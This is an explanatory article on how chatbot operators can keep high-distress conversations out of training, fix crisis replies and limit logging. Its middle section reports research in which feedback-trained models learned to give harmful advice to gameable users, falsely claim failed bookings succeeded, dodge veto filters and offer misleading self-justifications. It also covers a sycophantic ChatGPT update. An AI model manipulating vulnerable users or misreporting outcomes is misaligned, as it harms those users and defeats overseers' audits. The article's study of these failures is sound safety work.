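# Do-not-learn flags and frozen response policies for chatbots in high-distress conversations

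## What are these controls, and how does a deployed chatbot learn from a conversation?

A company that runs a chatbot can use what people type into it to build the next version. That is harder to defend when the person typing is suicidal, self-harming, psychotic or in danger from someone else, because the record is unusually sensitive and the person's liking for a reply may be weak evidence that it helped. Operators can apply three controls to these high-distress conversations. A do-not-learn flag keeps the data from changing the system, a frozen response policy sets in advance how the system replies, and a logging restriction limits what the operator stores. "Do-not-learn flag" and "frozen response policy" are descriptive names, not standard industry terms. Companies offer some of these controls in part under other names, such as training opt-outs, temporary chats and crisis banners.

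### One session and what it leaves behind

Consider a hypothetical user, Tomas, who opens a general-purpose chatbot one evening to shorten a cover letter. The first dozen messages are about verbs and paragraph length. Then he mentions that this is his fortieth application and that his family would be better off not hearing about the forty-first. The chatbot answers this indirect crisis cue with encouragement and a tighter draft. Six messages later, he writes that he has been thinking about suicide. The chatbot thanks him for saying so, asks whether he is safe right now, and gives him the number of a crisis line. Tomas presses the thumbs-up button, keeps talking for another fifty minutes, and comes back on the next two nights.

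The operator now has a transcript, a rating, the session length and a record of two return visits. A detector, which is any software that decides whether a message contains crisis cues, may have added a label. If the product has a memory feature, it may also have saved a note about him.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it writes, and most deployed chatbots keep them fixed during a conversation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that training adjusts these numbers slightly as the model works through examples, and the finished model then uses them to generate each response. Chatbots appear to learn as the user talks because the software feeds the conversation so far back into the model with every new message. That effect ends when the session closes, unless something carries part of the session onward. There are seven main ways a session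 can have a lasting effect.

| Route | What it takes from the session | What it alters | Do the chatbot's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in post-training | The text | The chatbot | Yes |
| Ratings as rewards | The thumbs-up | The chatbot | Yes |
| Reward model | The rating, or a reviewer's comparison of replies | The scoring model, then the chatbot it helps to train | Yes, at one remove |
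| A/B test and launch decision | Rating, usage, return visits | The choice of version that everyone gets | No training, but a new set of weights may replace the old |
| Memory | A note about the user | The text the model receives in that user's later chats | No |
| System prompt edit | Whatever staff noticed | The standing instructions for all users | No |
| Safety classifier training | The text and a label | The detector | No; the classifier's weights change |

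### Routes that change the weights

A transcript can alter the chatbot most directly during post-training. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days, describes the next steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely.

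Tomas's session could be used in either step. A clinician might rewrite the reply to his remark about his family, and the corrected version might become a fine-tuning example. His message might also serve as a prompt for reinforcement learning. Operators also fix bad crisis replies this way. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company uses data from real conversations, among other things, to find where risks emerge, and then post-trains the model to reduce them.

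The rating usually combines several signals. In a simple version the total reward for a reply is

R = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

where each r is the reply's score on one criterion, such as safety or expected user approval, and each a is the importance the developer gives to that criterion. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the a's. Say that one candidate reply to Tomas agrees that his situation is hopeless, and scores 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for approval. Another asks about his safety, and scores 0.9 and 0.5. If safety makes up 80% of the total, the second reply wins by 0.82 to 0.34. If approval makes up 70%, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.62, and training pushes the model towards it. In the update of April 2025, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding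 flattery and over-agreement in check.

A thumbs-up rates only the reply the user saw, but reinforcement learning needs scores for new replies, which a reward model provides. Developers commonly train a reward model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, each labeled with a person's judgment of which is better, until its scores predict those judgments. Ratings from ordinary users can supply similar evidence. The reward model then scores new replies to other people's prompts, so a preference Tomas expressed on a very bad night slightly influences how the chatbot talks to strangers. Deleting his transcript afterwards does not remove that influence, which remains in the weights of the reward model and of any chatbot trained with it.

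### Routes that leave the weights alone

In an A/B test, a company gives some users one version of a product and the rest another, then compares the results. The model isn't trained during the test, but the results can determine which weights all users get the following week. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in these tests. Before the April 2025 launch, some of its expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, while users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company launched the model based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

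If Tomas had been in such a test, his thumbs-up would have counted in favour of the version he was using. His long session and return visits might have counted too, depending on the operator. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company does not measure success by time spent or clicks. A company that does try to increase them would count the three nights Tomas spent chatting in despair as a good result.

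Memory affects only the user it describes. The product saves a fact, such as that Tomas is looking for work, and adds it to the text the model receives when he returns. ChatGPT now has a separate kind of memory for dangerous situations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. With these notes, the model need not treat Tomas on his fourth visit as someone who has only asked about cover letters. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. These were internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, and the company did not give the underlying rates, so the result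 is better evidence that responses improved than of how much they improved. It is still a reason to hesitate before deleting all memory of a crisis.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, publishes the prompts for its apps, and its *System Prompts* describes them as "periodically updated to improve Claude's responses". An employee who reads a few sessions like Tomas's and adds a line about indirect remarks can change the replies every user gets, without a training run. Editing the prompt is also fast: when the April 2025 update went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, then on Monday began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours.

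The last way a conversation can affect a chatbot is through safety classifiers, small models that operators train to pick out conversations that need attention. Real crisis conversations are obvious training material for them. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists being flagged for safety review as a ground for use separate from the user's permission, and says the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team. Under a rule like this, a flag on Tomas's session would be enough to allow its use in training. That training would leave the chatbot's weights unchanged but could still alter its behaviour, since a classifier can trigger a banner or block a reply. Staff can also change when the classifier does this by adjusting a threshold, without any training. In August 2025 OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds because its classifiers had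 sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

### The three controls, and how they come apart

A do-not-learn flag is a mark on a message, a session or a user that forbids the operator from using that data to change the system or choose between versions of it. This is broader than the opt-outs that companies now offer, which cover training but do not mention A/B tests. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, consumer users can opt out, but if they then rate a reply, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Tomas's single tap could therefore undo his opt-out for that conversation. Memory is a borderline case because a note about Tomas changes what the chatbot tells him and nobody else. An operator has to decide and state whether its flag covers memory.

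A frozen response policy is a way of replying to crisis cues that experts have approved in advance and that changes only through a formal review. Fixing a model's weights is not enough to create such a policy. The model's output is partly random, so the same message can get different answers on different days, and a new system prompt can change all of those answers at once.

Training a model to give a particular referral does not freeze its reply. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States and to Samaritans in the United Kingdom. But the company acknowledged that the model might point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages.

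Closer examples come from software around the model. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and brings up a banner directing the user to a helpline, a trained professional or resources for their country. ThroughLine, an organisation that works in online crisis support, supplies the resources. The banner is fixed, but the model still writes its own reply. Other systems replace the reply itself. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025), which is a viewpoint paper and not an empirical study, describes chatbots that switch to scripted lines such as "If you are in crisis, please call 988" once a guardrail activates. A frozen policy can be a fixed banner, a scripted reply, or a longer set of rules about what to ask and in what order.

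A logging restriction limits what the operator stores from a conversation, how long it is kept (retention), and who may open it. Storage deserves its own decision because the chat log may be the only account of the crisis. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist had known she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT persona Rottenberg had used as a therapist. A living user might badly want to keep such a record private, though their family might want to read it.

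Each control can operate alone. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat comes close to a do-not-learn flag without the other two controls. OpenAI does not train on these chats or create memories from them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and the setting does not restrict the model's replies. Turning off training in regular chats does not delete anything either, according to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*. The Claude.ai banner shows fixed helpline information but does not keep the conversation out of training if the user has allowed it.

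Suppose a service restricts only its logging. It deletes every transcript after a day but keeps the ratings and visit counts and uses them to choose its next model, so it still learns from Tomas even though it stores almost nothing about him.

People can also act on a crisis conversation without the system learning from it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which automated monitoring passes a possible self-harm case to a small team of trained reviewers. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, a friend or relative the user has nominated receives a short notice with no chat details. This requires no change to any model, but someone must be able to read the conversation. The feature could therefore work under a do-not-learn flag, but not under a rule that nothing may ever be stored or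 opened.

### How many conversations are at issue

In the best-known estimate, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups of users overlap, so together they make up between 0.15% and 0.22% of weekly users, excluding abuse and other dangers.

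OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not update the share. The company's May posts on safety summaries and trusted contacts did not update it either, and in August NPR still used the 2025 figure, which at 900 million users comes to about 1.35 million people a week. This estimate assumes that the share stayed the same while the product and its users changed. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly. Its estimates also depend on its classification of its own traffic, and operators of other products, such as companion apps, cannot use them to predict what to expect from their own users.

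If the shares are roughly right, taking every one of those messages out of training would remove only about one message in 2,000, but it would take away most of the examples from which a model could learn to handle a crisis. Because these users are so rare, harm to them is also hard to detect in a product test. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version in an A/B test and each rates it once, with 60% approving (these numbers are also invented). At OpenAI's rate, about 150 of them would be showing suicidal planning or intent. If approval among those 150 fell from 60% to zero, the overall figure would drop by 0.09 percentage points. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.15 points, so the people running the test would probably see no difference.

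## What happens when a chatbot is optimised on the reactions of distressed users?

An A/B test can overlook harm to a small group of users, and training on user approval can create that harm. If a few people approve of replies that hurt them, and the model can identify those people from the conversation, the best-scoring model is one that gives them those replies and responds differently to everyone else. The clearest demonstration, from 2024, used simulated users and a small model. Later evidence from real products is consistent with parts of it, but no published study appears to have repeated it with real people in crisis.

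### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, to please simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the users. In the therapy setting, each user consisted of background notes (age, job, history, habits of thought, character traits) and a message to the chatbot. Llama wrote a reply, and a second copy of Llama, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.

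They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that uses yes-or-no feedback to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. The updated model talked to a new batch of users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. An operator that regularly retrains its chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings its last version received runs much the same loop, but more slowly.

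The team tried this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A temptation, such as drinking, gambling or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket, room or table, which always runs into an error | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
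| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the action-advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy, since many people who are tempted to drink would rather be talked out of it. The team therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of harmful replies, and their notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rated harmful replies poorly, and their notes described them as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while advising the rest appropriately. The effect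 showed little sign of weakening at even smaller shares.

In two conversations from a run with 10% gameable users, the model gave opposite advice in response to the same message. An exhausted restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to use a little to get through the week. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to go ahead. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model praised the three days and argued against using again.

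Notes that call a user gullible make targeting easy, so the team also tested weaker cues, this time with half the users gameable. With no notes but fairly revealing messages, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When the messages revealed little, it struggled to tell users apart after one turn but managed it after two. When both groups had the same opening messages and differed only in their later replies, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm in users who liked red. A model can therefore exploit vulnerable users without recognising that they are vulnerable, by relying on any detail that correlates with approval of harmful replies. A long conversation contains many details that could serve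 as such a cue.

### Why targeting a few users pays

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. A chatbot can either validate or question a plan that the user will later regret. Validation raises the approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9 among 2% of users and lowers it from 0.7 to 0.3 among the other 98%.

| What the chatbot does | Approval among the 2% | Approval among the 98% | Average approval |
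|---|---|---|---|
| Never validates | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.696 |
| Always validates | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.312 |
| Validates only the 2% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

Training that maximises average approval will move away from general flattery, which is very unpopular here, and towards the targeting in the last row. Targeting raises the average by 0.8 percentage points, which is the 2% share multiplied by the 40-point rise in approval.

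An A/B test with 10,000 ratings per version would usually fail to detect this gain. With 100,000 per version, the gain would be clear, but it would look like an improvement, and the company would have a statistically sound reason to launch the model that exploits its most vulnerable users.

Training works on individual replies, so it can pick up a pattern that the average hides. If 2% of users are gameable, about three conversations in a batch of 160 would involve someone who rewards validation. If the top sixteenth, or ten conversations, are treated as thumbs-up, an enthusiastic rating from one of those three users counts as much as the same rating from anyone else.

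The model also has to tell the users apart. If it validates a share h of the gameable users and, by mistake, a share f of the others, its gain over never validating is

gain = 0.4 × (0.02h − 0.98f)

This is positive only if f is less than h/49. Even a model that recognised every gameable user would lose approval if it wrongly validated more than about 2% of the rest. The rates from the experiment with identical openings, 75% and 20%, raised average approval when half the users were gameable, but with 2% gameable they would lower it by about seven points. Williams and colleagues likewise expected those rates to shift with the share of gameable users. Targeting a rare group therefore requires clear cues. An open statement of suicidal intent is about as clear as a cue can be, while Tomas's remark that his family would be better off not hearing about his next application is much less clear. The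 experiment did not address whether people who write such things also reward harmful replies. Its twelve therapy topics included anger, gambling, social isolation and theft, but not suicide or self-harm.

### Why the standard tests missed it

The team ran three public tests on the trained models. The first uses quiz questions to check whether accuracy changes when the user hints at an answer. The second checks whether feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution gets warmer when the user claims to like the work. The third measures how toxic the model's completions of unfinished sentences are. In many cases the scores barely changed, even for models trained only on gameable users. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's.

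The harmful behaviour carried over to topics that the team had held out of training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests missed this because they used quiz questions, which involve no user for the model to exploit. A model that misbehaves only when certain cues are present will pass any test that omits them.

Showing the replies to another language model worked better. It could detect overt harm in the therapy and political conversations, though it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. But this required replies to prompts like those used in training, which outside testers don't normally have.

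The model's written reasoning was not much help either. The team asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to explain its motives before each reply. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor who skimmed the explanations would mostly have read about concern for the user's wellbeing. In the methamphetamine conversation, it wrote that it needed "to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". But the prompt had demanded deeper and deeper motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

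More recent audits simulate vulnerable users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes simulated users with depression who invite the chatbot to confirm their worst beliefs about themselves, or to support them in skipping therapy and avoiding friends. Others have psychosis and suspect that people are watching them. A model that had learned to validate depressed users could pass a general test for flattery and still fail one of these. The favourite-colour experiment suggests that even these audits are limited, since an auditor can only include cues that somebody has thought of.

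### Safety data and filters as remedies

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep using user ratings while preventing the harm. The simpler one added standard safety data, replies that people had already marked as better or worse, to every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve scores on the public tests, so the model looked safer but remained about as dangerous to the people it targeted.

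The other remedy was a "veto" filter. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked each conversation and removed those in which it classified the chatbot's behaviour as harmful. The team tried filters based on a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale, with anything scoring above 2 removed. A fourth version put the vetoed replies back into training as thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case, and combining their advantages did not produce a better one.

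In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Users who changed their minds never discovered the error. The filter let most of these replies through, even though its instructions stated that users could not see the booking system's responses and that hiding an error counted as deception.

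In therapy talk, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder. The model still learned to produce harmful replies consistently, from examples that had passed the filter. One plausible explanation is that, among the replies that pass, a gameable user still gives the highest rating to the one closest to what they want to hear. Training on those borderline replies keeps pushing the model in the same direction, and its new habits may not stop at what the filter would allow.

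### Larger models and other training methods

A model with 8 billion parameters is very small compared with current commercial chatbots. The team repeated the basic experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again rose significantly. They also argued that the training method should matter little, because flawed feedback causes the harmful behaviour and a stronger optimiser would exploit that feedback more effectively.

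Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give reasons to doubt this. They adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with half the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully a model behaved with gameable users than with the rest.

In therapy, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that every larger model exploited less than every smaller one). In action advice and politics, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Controlled changes to the settings showed that this reversal depended on features such as the role the prompt gives the model and whether the model must infer who is gameable. The therapy prompt casts the model as a counsellor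 and includes notes on the user's character, whereas the action advice prompt casts it as a general assistant that must judge from the wording of the message alone. The larger models in therapy also found harmless ways to earn high ratings.

Someone like Tomas usually talks to a general assistant that has no notes calling him gullible, so his situation is more like the action-advice setting than the therapy one. This comparison is an inference, and the advice conversations were about things like starting to smoke. Still, it is a reason not to assume a bigger model will be safer with distressed users.

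The training method mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which had the model write five replies to the same message and reinforced the ones that scored above the others. Earlier safety training protects the model here because it makes the worst replies so rare that they are unlikely to appear among the five. The 2024 team used KTO on the most extreme ratings from 160 different conversations, so a single unusual reply could enter the training data if its user liked it enough. An operator that selects its best-rated conversations from millions of chats is closer to the KTO setup.

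The protection could also fail late in training. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no rise in exploitation during the first half of therapy training and would have passed a check at the halfway point, but it then became more exploitative than the two smaller models in its family.

The study also tested whether safety benchmarks could predict which models would exploit users. Models that scored better on resisting sycophancy exploited users less in action advice, with a correlation of −0.87. In therapy, the same scores did not reliably predict exploitation, and most of the other benchmarks predicted little in any setting. These were short runs of 600 training examples on older, small models, and the 50% share of gameable users is far above 2%. The runs show that the 2024 result depends on conditions that nobody has measured for a current commercial system.

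### What has happened in real products

OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which it later withdrew, is the best-documented case of a company adding user ratings to the training rewards and getting a worse model. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

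OpenAI's tests failed in much the same way as the academic ones. Its offline evaluations and A/B test generally looked good, but none of its launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. It tested how its models responded to questions about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results are good.

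This episode is weaker evidence about ratings than it may seem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that each change might have contributed, and it did not publish a test of the rating signal alone. The model also flattered users in general rather than a particular group, and the company could see within two days that something was wrong. There would have been far less to notice if the same validation had reached only one user in fifty.

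Some companies optimise for engagement on purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons of replies. The team also trained small models to predict users' reactions, and used two of these predictions to choose training examples: whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Tomas kept typing for fifty minutes after he disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the reply he got would have scored well on both.

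In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, with depth of engagement rising by as much as 19.4%. The other version reduced depth of engagement by 2.9%, even though the reward model had preferred its replies to the old version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual range. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against the reward model, and capped this preference rate at 65% for later versions. Their engagement figures are averages over users, so they cannot show what happened to a small group in distress.

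Williams and colleagues pointed out that, as of 2024, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something seriously harmful came from companion apps that were publicly known to optimise user feedback. Nobody has shown that this training caused those cases, and companion apps may simply attract more lonely or unwell people.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real ratings, and its team included Anthropic researchers. They looked for Claude conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that strangers were conspiring against them or that they themselves were prophets. The team used language models to classify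 the conversations and summarise them in groups, so that researchers did not have to read individual chats.

The study used one of its two datasets, a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, to measure how common the problem was. Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which covers acute crises and immediate danger. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were more vulnerable.

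The finding about approval comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The paper gives the rates only in a chart, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

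Ratings also depended on whether people had noticed any harm. Approval was above average in conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgment, and these users often expressed regret. Negative ratings can therefore identify mistakes that users recognise, but users who have become convinced of a delusion may still rate the conversation positively.

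These results cannot show that people in crisis prefer harmful replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might have liked the warmth of one reply and not the bad advice in another. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a better answer. Users who choose to rate a chat may also be unusual. Finally, the comparison grouped ratings by what happened in the conversation, not by the user's state.

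Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would show the same preference. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Selecting from a larger number of replies approximates heavier training, and it barely changed the share that were disempowering. The conversations were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, but the result suggests that a more carefully built reward can avoid the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without correcting the behaviour.

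### Filtering the reply or excluding the user

Veto filters and do-not-learn flags exclude conversations for different reasons, so the veto experiments are not evidence that the flags fail. A veto filter screens the reply, and if the reply seems harmless, the conversation stays in training along with the vulnerable user's rating. A do-not-learn flag is based on the user's state and removes the conversation whether the reply was good or bad.

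In the invented example, a perfect flag would exclude all the 2%'s ratings from training, so validating those users would earn no reward. The filter, by contrast, only limits which replies can earn that reward.

Real detectors miss cases. If one caught 80% of the gameable users and flagged nobody else, about 0.4% of the remaining conversations would still come from gameable users, and the gain from targeting them would fall from 0.8 points to about 0.16. The model would also have to be much more accurate, since mistakenly validating more than about one in 245 of the other users would wipe out the gain. The remaining gameable users would probably have the faintest cues, which should make them harder to target. But in the 2024 experiment, targeting weakened little below 2% when the cues were plain, so a small remainder might still be enough if the model can pick up something that the detector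 can't.

A distress flag would also miss people who are gameable without being in crisis. The simulated users in the therapy setting were gameable because they approved of bad advice about temptations such as gambling, shopping or smoking. Few of them would trigger a detector built to find suicidal thinking or psychosis. The flag could also discard useful ratings, because a suicidal person may still recognise a bad reply and give it a thumbs-down.

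Once flagged conversations are excluded from training, the chatbot's behaviour towards distressed people depends on what it learns from everyone else. This works well in the invented example because the other 98% of users dislike validation, but it might have worked badly in April 2025. If ordinary users reward agreement, a model can learn to agree with everyone, including the people whose ratings the operator has excluded. A do-not-learn flag addresses flattery targeted at distressed users but offers little protection against general flattery.

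An operator can also change what it rewards. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes training a chatbot on conversations with simulated patients and scoring it on therapeutic skill and safety, but not on the patient's approval. After training, human raters' scores for skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the safety violations they found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. These results suggest that training on conversations about distress need not make a chatbot worse, and that much of the danger comes from using the distressed person's approval as the score. Because the patients were simulated, the results do not show that the chatbot would help real ones.

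No published experiment appears to have tested a do-not-learn flag directly. Because the code from the 2024 study is public, a reasonable first test would take little extra work. It would repeat the therapy training with 2% gameable users, remove conversations according to the user's state, and compare the result with that of the veto filters. The detector should miss a realistic share of cases, and some of the distressed users should give sensible ratings. If the trained model still encouraged harm in the users the detector had missed, excluding most high-distress conversations would not be enough, and an operator would also have to stop rewarding approval in the rest.

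## How is a high-distress conversation recognised, and how often is the detector wrong?

A do-not-learn flag protects only the conversations that a detector finds, and a scripted crisis reply appears only when something triggers it. Detectors can miss a crisis or raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary conversation. In published tests, they have missed between 1% and 58% of crises, depending on the software and on how openly the test messages expressed distress. Crises are so rare in everyday traffic that even an accurate detector's flags are usually false alarms.

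### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a list of words and phrases. It runs instantly, and staff can see exactly why it fired, but it cannot distinguish a suicidal user from a nurse preparing a lecture on suicide. It also misses any wording not on the list, such as "unalive", slang for killing oneself. Euphemisms are harder to detect because the words are ordinary. *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "I'm ready to go home", which might express a wish to die or just mean that a long shift is over. Clinicians can help write rules that are subtler than a word list, as in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026).

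A trained classifier scores each message based on the labelled examples it learned from. It can recognise phrasings that aren't on any list, though it may do worse on phrasings unlike its examples. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, trained one for suicide prevention. According to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, it was almost perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught only about 89% of a smaller, handmade set of indirect and coded cases.

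An operator can also give a general language model a written definition of a crisis and prompt it to classify each message. The operator can then change the definition by editing the prompt. The model can also use the meaning of the whole sentence, so "I'm drowning in work" need not trigger a flag. But large models are slow and expensive to run on every message, and they may label the same message differently on a second run.

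Both classifiers and language models can process earlier messages along with the latest one. Tomas's remark about his family is easy to overlook on its own, but looks quite different once he has mentioned suicide. Earlier messages may even be needed to understand later ones. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations for *Beyond Simulations*. One user explained a private code of symbols and colours for suicidal thoughts, then used the code alone, and the classifier missed it.

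### Tests on single messages

Sensitivity is the share of crises that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of ordinary cases that it leaves unflagged. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) measured both for a filter from Verily, the health technology company that employed most of the team. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions. Other language models wrote 1,800 English test messages, which two clinicians labelled. Half of the messages were crises, covering suicide, self-harm, psychosis, abuse, neglect, eating disorders, substance misuse, violence and mixtures of these.

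The team also tested the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a public NVIDIA dataset and ran general-purpose content filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA on both sets.

| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated set | Specificity, simulated set | Sensitivity, external set | Specificity, external set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
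| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The simulated set was easy to classify because about 91% of its crisis messages stated the danger outright and its ordinary messages were about topics such as appointments, insurance and test results. The categories listed for the ordinary messages do not include grief, heartbreak or dark jokes, which are much harder for a detector. Verily's false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated set to 14.1% on the external set.

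OpenAI's filter looks worse on the simulated set than it probably is, because neither it nor the other general filter covers every kind of crisis that Verily chose. When the test was limited to suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's filter caught 88% of cases. An operator comparing products therefore needs to check which kinds of crisis each one covers before comparing scores.

Verily's two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which messages indicated a crisis, but this also suggests that the messages were clear-cut. Experts agree much less on messages that weren't written for a test. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gathered about 239,000 messages from 12 public mental health datasets, some of them synthetic, and sampled 2,252. Four experts sorted 206 of the sampled messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent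 thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or no crisis.

Any two experts gave the same label only about 66% of the time. Their average kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.55. Most disagreements were over anxiety; when one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts slightly better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.645. The team then used it to label the remaining 2,046 messages. No human labelled those, so the share of crises the model missed among them is unknown. The results suggest that a model can apply such definitions about as consistently as experts can, and that some apparent detector errors are disagreements about what a crisis is.

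The same study had five chatbots answer the messages with no separate detector. GPT-4o-mini, now judging the replies, rated between 0.26% and 2.79% of each chatbot's replies harmful. Self-harm messages were the worst category for most of the chatbots, with the harmful share reaching 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. A chatbot's own training therefore offers some protection when a detector misses a crisis. But all five handled indirect signals poorly, so that protection is weakest for the messages detectors are most likely to miss.

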